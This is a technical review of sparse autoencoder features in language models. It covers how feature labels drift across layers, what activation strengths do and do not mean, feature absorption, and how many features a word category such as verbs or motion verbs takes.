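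A feature for panic, though unrelated to motion, shows why changing labels are poor evidence of drift. Balcells and colleagues followed it from layer 0 to layer 5 and found correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between neighbouring layers, which means the features fire on nearly the same tokens. GPT-3.5 nevertheless labelled it as terms for panic and anxiety at layer 0, as the word "panic" at layer 2, and as words for urgency or crisis at layer 4. Someone reading only the labels might conclude that GPT-2 turns an emotion into a word and then into a situation. Correlating #632 at layer 0 with #1389 at layer 1, both of which GPT-4o mini labelled as the word "moving", could establish whether they are one feature.

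Balcells and colleagues also found features that became more specialised in later layers. One at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 responds to evidence in court. Similarly, a general feature for "run" could be followed in later layers by separate features for sport and management.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided the matching problem by training one autoencoder on the vectors from all layers, so that a feature has the same number and direction everywhere. They worked mainly with the Pythia family of decoders but included GPT-2 small. For each feature j and token t, they calculated how its activation h_j is distributed over the layers:

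P(layer ℓ | t, j) = h_j(x_t,ℓ) / Σ h_j(x_t,ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′

The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer for that token. If a feature is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 10 on another, the variance is zero for each token but 16 for the two together.

Lawson and colleagues found that, for a single token, a feature was usually active in a narrow range of layers, often just one. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. The variance in the layers where a feature was active for a single token was only about 1–10% of that feature's overall variance. Over 10 million tokens, however, individual features were active at many different layers, and their variance was 54–88% of the total for all features, depending on the model.

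This seems to conflict with the panic feature, but the two methods define persistence differently. Balcells and colleagues compared where features fire, so the panic feature could have a different direction at each layer and still count as the same feature. A multi-layer autoencoder requires the direction to stay similar too. To allow for changing directions, Lawson and colleagues also used transformations trained by other researchers to bring each layer's vectors closer to the final layer's form. The results were broadly similar.

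Their autoencoder also keeps only the 32 strongest features per vector, so a feature can disappear from a layer because 32 others are stronger there. Replacing GPT-2 small's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.76. The increase for Bloom's separate autoencoders was below 0.3, though it was measured on different text. The single dictionary may therefore miss more of the information GPT-2 uses.

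### Better labels and newer feature sets

Recent work addresses the labels in different ways. Liu and Han had people annotate their directions and test some of them with controlled prompts. This is more practical than annotating Bloom's set because their method finds at most 768 directions per layer in GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia now lists their directions among its feature sets for the model. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) instead describes features from Bloom's layer 6 autoencoder using graphs of what activates together when they fire. This could help distinguish features with similar top tokens, but the study covers only one layer, so it cannot test the drift.

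Newer labelling models can also be more exact. In Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o mini labelled feature #2949 at layer 20 as verbs of movement, while Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it as "move" and its variations. The second label fits better, since eight of the feature's top ten logits are forms of "move". This is another late-layer feature tied to one word, as Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers.

Feature #3075, at layer 18 of the same model, is a better candidate for a general motion feature. All three of its automatic labels mention movement, and its top logits include "into", "away", "up" and "across". In GPT-2 small, #5169 and #15125 have similar top logits. However, path verbs such as "enter" and "reach" rarely need these words, while "look" and "shout" can take "into" or "across" without describing motion. Such a feature might therefore track verbs that combine with direction words, and miss path verbs. Comparing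 its activation on "entered", "crawled" and "looked" would help test this.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended open feature sets to the newer Gemma 3 models. In the 27-billion-parameter version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled feature #13475 at layer 16 as "movement to locations". The dictionary has about 262,000 features, more than ten times as many as each of Bloom's. The feature's top logits include "il", "robuste" and "timers", which have no apparent connection to movement. This doesn't refute the label, because projecting the feature's direction straight onto the vocabulary ignores how it can influence the output through the later layers of the 62-layer model. The label is still only a hypothesis, since Neuronpedia lists no score for how well it predicts the feature's activations.

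## What the strength of a feature's activation means

A feature's activation strength is only a weight in a sum, and its meaning depends on the feature, the layer and how researchers trained the autoencoder. A high value does not necessarily indicate more motion or a better example of motion, though feature pages can give that impression by highlighting the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly.

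### The word "growing"

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looks at the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* that begins "Whenever I find myself growing grim". "Growing" is not a motion verb, but one of the features that fire on it concerns physical verbs. Grindrod used the online display that Bricken and colleagues published for their one-layer model, and found four features with a noticeable activation:

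| Feature | Human label | Strength, % of the feature's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| #347 | "grow" / "grown" | 45.44 |
| #3962 | words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" | 15.02 |
| #3139 | word endings with "-ing" | 12.43 |
| #3663 | physical or body-related verbs | 8.29 |

The figure of 8.29 means the physical-verb feature reached about a twelfth of its highest activation, not that physical action makes up 8.29% of the meaning of "growing".

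Grindrod asks whether a model builds word meanings out of features, much as "bachelor" can be defined as "unmarried" and "man". He defends a rival view, holism, which holds that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, and that a model captures these relations as distances between vectors. In his example, the "grow" feature supplies most of the word's core meaning, while the other three features mainly describe its form and its role in the sentence. Grindrod chose this example because so few features fire, which should favour the view he rejects, that meanings are built from features.

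He also argues, more generally, that rebuilding a vector from features doesn't show that the features are parts of a meaning. If someone printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten strips, the strips could be recombined into words, but we would learn nothing from them about what the words mean. He adds that it is unclear what a partial activation would mean for an all-or-nothing idea, for example if the "royal" feature in "king" were at half strength.

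A defender of features can answer much of this. Several features may specify a concept jointly. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). The "grow" feature might also have parts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes work in which a second autoencoder, trained on the directions of the first, split a feature for "Einstein" into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". And when researchers alter some features, the model's predictions change in ways that fit the features' labels.

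The four features in this example also did not need to represent the whole meaning of "growing". Bricken and colleagues' features reconstruct only the activations of the model's MLP, and the word's lookup-table vector reaches the output separately through the residual stream.

Grindrod's argument is stronger against treating features as parts of a definition than against using them to find a category. A feature could activate on every motion verb without being part of what those verbs mean.

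His reading of #3663 also has a problem, because the model processes text from left to right and had not yet reached "mouth" when it computed the activation on "growing". He notes that the feature activates most strongly on verbs that involve body parts, as in "his knees flexed", which seems to fit a sentence about growing grim about the mouth. At most, though, the feature could reflect a prediction that a body part might follow.

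### Three readings of a high value

Suppose a motion feature has a strength of 8 on one verb and 4 on another. The feature's direction then has twice as much weight in the autoencoder's reconstruction for the first verb as for the second. There are at least three ways to interpret this difference.

A stronger activation may represent higher confidence that the category applies, for instance because the context rules out the "manage" sense of "ran". It may also mean that the verb is a more central member of the category, as "walk" probably is than "seep". Or it may mean that the event has more of some property, such as speed, which is higher in sprinting than in strolling.

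Another, simpler view is that the size of a positive value has no meaning of its own. *Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This definition distinguishes 0 from 4 but doesn't explain what the difference between 4 and 8 means.

"Sprint" and "stroll" alone can't separate these readings, since the two verbs also differ in how common they are and in the texts they appear in. Better comparisons change one thing at a time, and they put the relevant words before the verb so that a decoder can use them:

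| Reading | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "On the track she ran" and "Last year she ran" | A higher value on "ran" after "track" |
| Centrality | Unambiguous motion verbs that people have rated as better or worse examples of motion | Values that follow the ratings among equally common verbs |
| Degree | "She quickly walked" and "She slowly walked" | A higher value on "walked" after "quickly" |

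Comparing "walk" with "sprint" would also help, because the activation should be higher on "walk" if it reflects centrality and higher on "sprint" if it reflects degree. Each test would need many verbs and sentences. The adverb test also needs controls such as "happily", because attention can bring information about any adverb into the vector at "walked".

According to the automatic labels for "growing", feature #347 activates more strongly when "grow" refers literally to an increase in size, and more weakly on related words such as "rise" and "expand". This fits centrality, but it also fits certainty, because a literal use may be easier to recognise. The label for #3139 mentions stronger activations on common verbs, which could be due to word frequency.

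### How well labels hold at low and high strengths

Anthropic has published tests of whether a feature's label still fits when the feature fires weakly. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which is easy to test because a program can check which characters are Arabic. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. Arabic's share of tokens was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its strength was above 5.

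When the Arabic feature is barely active, the token isn't Arabic three times out of four, even though Arabic is still about 190 times as common among those tokens as in the text overall. The result also counts against the general view that a feature's strength measures how much of a property a token has. A character either belongs to the Arabic script or doesn't, so differences in strength between Arabic tokens can't show how Arabic they are.

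In a wider test of labels, the same study had a person score 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The ranges were evenly spaced between zero and each item's maximum. Labels fitted the higher ranges better than the lower ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature may point at a slight angle to the ideal direction, which would make it respond weakly to things that have little to do with its label.

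Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well texts matched a feature's label, using about 1,000 activations for each of four features. Texts that activated a feature strongly matched its label consistently, while those that activated it more weakly matched less well. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and one for transit infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which holes to put machine parts through. Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so a typical feature may match its label less well.

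They offer several explanations for weak activation, including lower confidence, less central examples, flaws in the autoencoder, interference between overlapping directions and slightly wrong labels, but their data do not show which is right. The first two explanations correspond to certainty and centrality. The bridge feature's weak response to other landmarks seems to reflect centrality, but it would also occur if the directions for San Francisco landmarks overlapped.

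Activation strength can also reflect the model's prediction of what comes next. Bricken and colleagues' feature for DNA sequences already fires on the punctuation that introduces a sequence. A motion feature might similarly fire on "began to" because a motion verb is likely to follow.

The physical-verb feature's activation on "growing" was near the bottom of its range, where labels are least reliable, so it is little evidence that the model treated "growing" as a physical action.

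### Intensity as scaling

The degree reading is related to the idea that models represent information linearly. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposes two conditions for calling a representation linear. Under "composition as addition", a model represents several features at once by adding their vectors. Under "intensity as scaling", a feature becomes more intense when its vector gets longer without changing direction.

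Olah also applies this to features with more than one dimension. Each point on such a feature has its own ray, a line running outwards from zero. Moving along a ray changes the intensity, and moving to a different ray changes the meaning. On this view, "stroll" and "sprint" could lie on one ray at different distances, which would make speed a matter of intensity. They could also lie on different rays, which would make strolling and sprinting different kinds of motion, each with its own intensity.

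A single activation isn't enough to tell whether a vector represents a feature's meaning at half intensity or a different meaning at full intensity. If the feature's encoder takes the dot product of a vector with a direction of length 1 and adds no constant, a vector of length 0.5 along that direction (the first case) gives an activation of 0.5. A vector of length 1 at 60 degrees to that direction (the second case) also gives 0.5, because cos 60° = 0.5.

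Intensity as scaling is a proposed definition, not an experimental result, and Olah says he is not confident that it will last. The definition also doesn't specify what "intensity" refers to. If it refers to the model's certainty, Grindrod's half-strength "royal" makes sense as a weaker indication that someone is royal.

### Why raw values do not compare

Activation strengths have no common unit. A feature's contribution to the reconstructed vector is its strength multiplied by its direction, so the length of the direction matters:

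size of contribution = f_i × ‖d_i‖

Suppose a walking feature has a strength of 8 and a direction of length 0.5, and a travel feature has a strength of 5 and a direction of length 1. Walking adds a vector of length 8 × 0.5 = 4 and travel adds one of length 5 × 1 = 5, so travel contributes more despite its lower strength. Bricken and colleagues avoid this mismatch by giving every direction a length of 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary, but multiply each strength by the length of its direction and report the result as the activation.

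Even with equal lengths, each feature has its own range. Dividing each feature's strength by its maximum, as in the "growing" table, can reverse the order of two features. If the maximum were 60 for #3663 and 10 for #347, their raw strengths on "growing" would be about 5.0 and 4.5, so the physical-verb feature, #3663, would be the stronger of the two before division. The maximum is also a single extreme value, so it can change when researchers examine more text.

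Features also have different starting points, because each has its own constant b_i. If w_i · x = 6 for two features with constants −1 and −4, their strengths are 5 and 2.

The sparsity penalty then pushes the values down. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an autoencoder can lower its loss by giving up some accuracy in exchange for smaller activations. The simplest case is a vector that contains an amount a of one feature's direction, where the direction has length 1 and no other feature fires. The loss is then:

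(a − f)² + λf

Its minimum is at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that value is negative. With λ = 1, a true amount of 5 becomes 4.5, an amount of 1 becomes 0.5, and an amount of 0.4 becomes 0. The two larger amounts stay in the same order, but their ratio changes from 5:1 to 9:1. A real encoder is a learned approximation that handles many overlapping features at once, so its distortion is less regular.

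Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured the effect in a toy model with 32 artificial features in eight dimensions. He kept each autoencoder's choice of active features fixed and adjusted only their strengths to rebuild the vectors as well as possible. With the L1 penalty, the strengths rose by 22.5% on average, but they barely changed in an autoencoder that keeps only the k strongest features instead of using this penalty. The exact percentage applies only to this toy model, but the formula predicts the direction of the change.

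Newer autoencoders reduce this shrinkage in different ways, which makes their values harder to compare with those of older ones. Gated autoencoders calculate whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires, and only the first is penalised. JumpReLU autoencoders set activations below a threshold to zero (*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). With a threshold of 3, a feature at 3.1 has only just fired, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder it could also fire at any value between 0 and 3.1. Autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features, like the multi-layer one of Lawson and colleagues, in effect have a different threshold for each token.

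Feature activations are also hard to compare between layers because GPT-2's vectors get longer with depth. Suppose one motion feature contributes 8 to a vector of length 80, and another contributes 12 to a vector of length 240 in a later layer. The second contribution is larger, but it is only 5% of its vector's length, compared with 10% for the first. GPT-2 rescales each vector before a block processes it, so this percentage may matter more than the raw size.

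Templeton and colleagues rescaled their model's vectors to a standard average length before training, but they studied only one layer. Rescaling each layer separately would remove the difference in average length between layers, but the features' ranges, thresholds and meanings could still differ.

### Why zero does not show absence

If a motion feature does not activate on "walk", the model may still represent walking as motion, because a feature for "walk" can already carry the motion information. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and they show that training for sparsity encourages it whenever a specific property always comes with a general one.

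Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. Then they changed the data so that one feature, which we can call walking, occurred only with a more common one, which we can call motion. The autoencoder learned a motion feature that fired only when walking was absent, and a walking feature whose direction combined walking and motion. It could then rebuild every vector accurately with one active feature instead of two.

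The main evidence from language models concerns spelling, not word meaning. In an autoencoder at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature #6510 fires on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short". Feature #1085, which fires on forms of the word "short", fires there instead. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for the starting letter and found that #1085 aligned with the probe's direction only about a fifth as much as #6510 did. But #1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much in that direction. A causal test confirmed that the component of #1085 along the probe's direction carried the information about the starting letter.

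Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of open ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive. It misses cases where a word-specific feature partly replaces the general feature, which still fires weakly.

Large dictionaries are more likely to have separate features for common words, so a general motion feature might be weak or inactive on "walk" and "run" but strong on "trudge". Someone who took activation strength as a measure of how central a word is to the category would wrongly conclude that trudging is a better example of motion than walking. The general feature's low value on "walk" would reflect how the dictionary divides information among its features.

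A feature can also fail to activate on a relevant passage because its label is broader than what the feature responds to. Anthropic used a model to search 160,000 short passages for ones that were highly relevant to brain science, transit infrastructure or tourist attractions. The features that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted for these topics did not activate on most of those passages. Other features often activated instead, including one that tended to activate very close to the word "brain". But the researchers could not explain every clear case this way, so the dictionary may be missing some of the information.

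In Bal's toy model, a feature can also fail to fire for a concept because two concepts share one direction with opposite signs, and a standard encoder outputs zero on the negative side. As a result, two of 22 concepts in a well-trained autoencoder had a closely matching direction whose feature never fired for them. If a model represented upward and downward movement this way, a feature might fire on "rise" but not on "fall". *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explores whether such opposites need separate features.

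### Which comparisons are sound

The safest comparison is between activations of the same feature, from the same autoencoder, on different tokens. If a feature has strength 6 on "crawled" and 3 on "entered", its direction contributes twice as much to the reconstruction for "crawled". To test whether the higher strength is also better evidence of motion, an experimenter could group many tokens by strength and measure what share of each group are motion verbs used in a motion sense. If the share is 95% both around 3 and around 6, a strength of 6 is hardly better evidence than a strength of 3 that a token is a motion verb.

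Different features at one layer are comparable by the size of their contributions, but this says nothing about how much each contributes to motion. For that, an experimenter needs a separate estimate of the motion direction, v, perhaps from a probe. With v scaled to length 1, the total is:

motion in the reconstruction = Σ f_i (d_i · v)

This measure includes motion information that a feature for "walk" has absorbed, even if the general motion feature is inactive. But its accuracy is limited by the estimate of v, and it leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

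It is better to compare features from different layers by their patterns of activation than by their activation values. An experimenter can run the same sentences through both layers and check whether the features' activations put the verbs in a similar order, or correlate the activations as Balcells and colleagues did. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by ten changes neither result. A strong correlation would show that the features respond to similar tokens, but not that either layer represents motion more strongly.

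## How many sparse features one word category takes

A general motion feature may fail to fire on "walk" because a feature for that one word already carries the information. To count a category's features, a researcher therefore has to start from the category and collect every feature that helps identify it. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) did this for parts of speech in Llama 3 8B.

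Parts of speech, such as noun, verb and preposition, are grammatical categories, not semantic ones. "Walk" and "believe" are both verbs, so a feature for verbs is no evidence of a feature for motion. The same method still applies to motion, because it needs only a set of tokens, a label for each and an autoencoder. But the numbers may differ, because word endings and neighbouring words are good clues to a word's part of speech and much poorer clues to whether it describes motion.

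### From a probe to a list of features

The texts come from GUM, a collection of English academic writing, blogs, news and other genres. It contains 252,284 words and punctuation marks, each labelled with one of 17 categories. Bondielli and colleagues ran the texts through Llama and passed the vectors from layer 30, near the end of the model, through an openly available autoencoder with 131,072 features.

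When Llama splits a word into pieces, the paper uses the vector at the first piece, on the grounds that the word's identity first becomes available there. This is a doubtful choice for a decoder, because the vector at the first piece contains no information from the pieces that follow.

For each category, they trained a linear probe to separate its tokens from all others, with the feature activations as input. An L1 penalty pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, but 7,404 features kept a non-zero weight in the probe for verbs. Bondielli and colleagues then ranked the features with positive weights, those whose firing counts towards the category, from the largest weight down. Coverage measures how much of the category the top k features reach:

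Cov(k) = tokens of the category on which at least one of the top k features fires / all tokens of the category

The size of the group is the smallest k for which coverage is at least 95%.

Suppose a text contains five motion verbs: "walked", "ran", "went", "went" and "entered". The top-ranked feature fires on "walked" and "ran", the second on "ran" only, the third on both cases of "went" and the fourth on "entered". Coverage is 40% with one feature, still 40% with two, 80% with three and 100% with four, so the group has four members. The second feature adds no coverage, so the other three would have been enough. Because the procedure takes features in rank order until coverage is sufficient, the group can be larger than the smallest possible set.

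The order is also somewhat arbitrary. A feature with large activation values needs less weight to have the same effect on the probe, so it can rank below a less useful feature with small values. Coverage also doesn't measure how often a feature fires outside the category, so a feature that fired on every word would cover any category completely.

### Fifty-two features for verbs

The table shows results for eight of the 17 categories. The group sizes are calculated from percentages that Bondielli and colleagues report, such as 0.70% of 7,404 for verbs.

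| Category | Features with non-zero weight | Group size at 95% coverage | Coverage on new text | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 10,043 | 34 | 94.9% | 0.336 |
| Verbs | 7,404 | 52 | 95.2% | 0.303 |
| Adjectives | 8,877 | 81 | 94.4% | 0.305 |
| Adverbs | 5,218 | 72 | 96.0% | 0.217 |
| Prepositions | 6,511 | 16 | 98.1% | 0.350 |
| Determiners ("the", "a") | 2,647 | 11 | 97.7% | 0.350 |
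| Conjunctions ("and", "or") | 645 | 4 | 97.6% | 0.261 |
| Interjections | 1,010 | 38 | 92.4% | 0.093 |

Every category in the table has more than one feature, though even the largest group is a tiny share of the dictionary. Categories with few members, such as conjunctions, have the smallest groups. Bondielli and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the model represents conjunctions more abstractly than verbs, since a few features for individual words would cover "and", "or" and "but". Similarly, some of the 52 verb features may respond to verbs in general and others to individual verbs such as "be" or "say", and the count doesn't distinguish between them.

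Together, the 17 groups contain 498 different features, 12% of which belong to more than one group. A classifier that used only these 498 features to choose among all 17 categories was 87% accurate in cross-validation, which Bondielli and colleagues describe as comparable to using every feature. They also report 89% accuracy, but that figure probably comes from the text used for training, because the matching category-by-category results cover 177,410 tokens, about 70% of the collection.

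Replacing half of the 498 features with random ones lowered accuracy to 69%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 24%. So the choice of features matters, but this is an easy test to pass. Most features in a large dictionary rarely fire, so a random set gives the classifier little information. Replacements that fire about as often as the originals would make a fairer comparison.

The total also changed little with depth, from 530 features at layer 2 to 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30. Counts for individual categories changed more. The noun group grew from 12 features to 38 and then shrank to 34, while the preposition group shrank from 71 to 35 to 16. A similar total at two layers therefore does not mean that the model organises each category the same way at both.

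### Groups that fire on each other's words

Coverage of about 95% on new text shows that the verb group fires on nearly all verbs. To find out what else fires on them, Bondielli and colleagues computed M(c, c′), the share of tokens in category c on which at least one feature from the group for c′ fires. Distinctiveness is then:

D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, c′), summed over all 17 groups c′

D for verbs would be 1 if only the verb group fired on them, and 1/17, or about 0.06, if all 17 groups fired equally often. D averaged 0.27 across the categories. For verbs, M(c, c) is 0.952 and D is 0.303, so the sum is about 3.1. On a typical verb, the verb group therefore fires along with about two other groups.

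Bondielli and colleagues explain a D of 1 as a group that fires only on its own category, but their formula doesn't measure that. If the verb group also fired on every noun, the score for nouns would fall and the score for verbs would stay the same. For a motion group, it matters more how often the group fires on words unrelated to motion, which the formula leaves out.

A second test comes closer to measuring it. Bondielli and colleagues put 160 nouns and 20 verbs into short sentences such as "I see the dog" and "I walk", and counted a group as predicting its category whenever any feature in the group fired. Recall, the share of correct categories that the groups predicted, averaged 0.94. But precision, the share of predictions that were correct, averaged 0.19, because about five groups fired on each token and usually one of them was right.

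Precision is low partly because some features fire on whatever token comes first. When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of a sentence, these activations moved from "I" to "1". This lowers precision most in short sentences like "I walk", where the first token is half the sentence. Precision was 0.16 for that pattern and 0.19 when the sentence also had an adverb and a full stop. But it was still only 0.21 for sentences like "I had a loyal dog.", so the groups must also fire wrongly on later tokens.

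Some of the overlap makes linguistic sense. The verb and noun groups overlap on words like "drink", which can be a verb or a noun, and the adjective group often fires on nouns, which adjectives modify. A motion group would probably overlap with features for direction words such as "into", or for the nouns "walk" and "run".

### How much the word alone explains

As a control task, Bondielli and colleagues gave each word form a random part of speech and retrained the probe. They also trained probes on Llama's raw vectors. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

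| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Features at layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Features at layer 30, random labels | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Raw vectors at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Raw vectors at layer 0 (lookup table) | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The paper gives two macro-F1 values for the probe with real labels, 0.78 in a table and 0.97 in the text. The 0.97 must be a mistake, probably 0.79 with its digits swapped. The text also gives a gap of 34–37 points over the probe with random labels. That fits an accuracy of 0.88 and a macro-F1 of 0.79, whereas a macro-F1 of 0.97 would make the gap 55 points.

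This gap shows that words with the same part of speech have something in common, but not that the features depend on how those words are used in a sentence. A probe on the lookup table, which involves no context, did exactly as well as the one on the features, so knowing the word and which other words have similar vectors is enough to reach 88%. The random labels are harder to predict because they don't follow these similarities. Bondielli and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the gap that the identity of the word plays a minor role.

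The raw vectors at layer 30 did better than either, probably because they also contain information from context, which a probe needs to tell "to drink" from "the drink". The sparse features seem to lose some of that information, or at least make it harder to extract. Bondielli and colleagues say the advantage of their sparse-feature probe is that it shows which parts of the representation matter, and they do not claim that sparse features make better probes. They also point out that theirs used about an eighth as many inputs as the raw vectors.

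### Sentence pairs instead of labelled text

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, select features by contrast. For each of 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, they wrote 50 sentences that contain it and changed each one as little as possible to remove it. "My grandmother was a nurse", for instance, became "My grandmother worked as a nurse". They ran the pairs through Llama 3.1 8B and scored the features at every layer on two probabilities:

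PS = P(feature is on with the phenomenon, given that it is off without it)

PN = P(feature is off without the phenomenon, given that it is on with it)

PS measures sufficiency and PN measures necessity. Suppose a feature is on in 40 of the 50 original sentences, and is off in the edited versions of 32 of those 40. PN is then 32/40, or 0.80. If the feature is off in 36 edited sentences in total, PS is 32/36, or 0.89. Jing and colleagues rank features by the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.84, and have GPT-4o check the top ten.

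This is a stricter way to choose features than coverage, because it penalises a feature that fires in both sentences. Jing and colleagues' past-tense feature fired on all 80 past-tense test sentences and on none of the 80 with "-ing". But they also require the edit to preserve the sentence's meaning, which is impossible for motion. Changing "crawled under the table" to "crouched under the table" keeps the posture and the place but removes the motion, which changes the meaning. Two contrasts on their list are close to motion. One is between states and actions, and the other is between events with a natural endpoint, such as entering a room, and events without one, such as rolling along.

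They then tested whether the features affect the model's output by setting an activation to 10 or 0 and having GPT-4o judge the resulting text. Raising politeness features made the text more polite in 60% of trials, compared with 32% for random features. Switching features off had less effect. For similes, this had the intended effect in 48% of trials, slightly below the 52% for random features. Jing and colleagues suggest that other features make up for the one switched off.

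Their own follow-up offers little support for this explanation, though it would fit the idea that a category has many features. When they changed up to four simile or politeness features at once in a single layer, the difference between the effect of those features and that of random features hardly grew. The features that compensate could be in other layers. The value of 10 is also extreme. Features for English word forms at layer 8 had an average maximum of 0.35, so 10 is almost thirty times that, and raising the past-tense feature at that layer made the text incoherent.

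Grammatical number, which is again not a semantic category, gives a clearer causal result. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed the plural features from subjects like "the men" in Pythia-70M, a very small decoder, and the model switched to singular verbs such as "is". Singular features had less influence, which suggests that the model marks plural and treats singular as the default. Only some of the features they found on plural nouns affect the verb. A count like the 52 for verbs may therefore include many features that track a category without affecting how the model uses it.

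Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, explain why such edits need care. Replacing a vector with its edited reconstruction also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the output may change for that reason alone. Adding only the difference avoids this:

x′ = x + Σ (f′_i − f_i) d_i

Here f′_i is the new activation of feature i. Even then, an edit can change the output through a route the model does not normally use, and removing a feature the model does use can have no effect if another route carries the same information.

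### Sparse probes against simple baselines

The gap between features and raw vectors also appears outside parts of speech. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested both on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of these tasks concern whole texts or facts rather than word categories. For each task, they trained a probe on the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 features. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied to the raw vectors.

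Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse probes to the five standard methods improves performance. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. With Gemma 2 9B, they chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the five standard methods alone. Sparse probes also brought no average gain when training examples were few or when one class was much rarer than the other, and both problems would be common with motion verbs.

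Sparse features did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A feature group selected on "walk" and "run" could fail in the same way on "trudge" or "ascend".

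Some categories may also be spread across too many features for a short list to capture. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that no single feature at layer 6 of GPT-2 small explained more than 6% of the variation in the model's confidence, while linear probes explained over 35%. Confidence is not a word category, but the result shows that a linear probe can capture much more of a property than any single feature does.

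### Why use features at all

A probe on the raw vectors is better for testing whether a layer distinguishes motion verbs from other verbs, but sparse features are more useful for finding out what the distinction consists of. A motion probe gives one direction and one score, and if it wrongly classifies "gesture" and "wave" as motion verbs, the direction does not show why. A group of features might contain one for legs, one for vehicles, one for "into" and "across", and several for single verbs, and a researcher can examine each on new text or switch it off.

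Kantamneni and colleagues, whose results are the least favourable to features, acknowledge that features can separate several properties that contribute independently, whereas a standard probe finds only the single most relevant direction. In a task on telling AI-written from human text, for example, one of the best features fired mainly on full stops, which led the researchers to notice that the AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop. They could also have found this by looking at the tokens that logistic regression scored highest, but public sites like Neuronpedia make the search much easier with features.

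A group of features can also work as a classifier that people can interpret. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that each fire mostly on one of 15 languages. Choosing the language whose features fired most often identified a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard tool. Language is much easier to recognise than motion, though, and how well people can interpret the classifier depends on how accurate the feature labels are. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but had been automatically labelled as names of researchers.

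The best argument for sparse features is probably that they can reveal distinctions nobody thought to label. Lamsiyah and colleagues also see a use for them in exploration beyond a fixed prediction task. A lower probe score matters less in exploration, as long as a probe on the raw vectors confirms any distinctions found with the features.

### A proposal for Levin's motion verbs

The procedure of Bondielli and colleagues isn't specific to parts of speech, so a researcher could also run it on Levin's classes of manner-of-motion and directed-motion verbs. The following is a proposal for doing so.

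Each occurrence of a word should have its own label. The comparison tokens should all be verbs, because otherwise the probe could succeed by using features for verbs in general. Some of these verbs should describe manner without motion, like "mutter". When the model splits a verb into pieces, the last piece is a better source for the vector than the first.

A test of whether a group of features extends to new words should leave some verbs out of the training data entirely. GUM's test texts are new, but they use mostly the same words as the training texts, so high coverage on them does not show that the group extends to new words. A general motion feature would pass a test on held-out verbs, while a group of 52 features that each respond to a different verb would fail it.

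Coverage also needs an adjustment. "Go" and "come" are so common that two features for single words might cover a large share of all motion tokens. Giving each of the V held-out verbs equal weight prevents this:

verb coverage(k) = (1/V) Σ share of verb v's occurrences on which at least one of the top k features fires

The researcher should report the share of held-out motion verbs on which the k features fire alongside the share of non-motion verbs on which they fire. If three features fire on 95% of held-out motion verbs and 4% of other verbs, that would be good evidence for a compact category. If 60 features fire on 95% of held-out motion verbs and 70% of other verbs, the features mostly respond to verbs in general.

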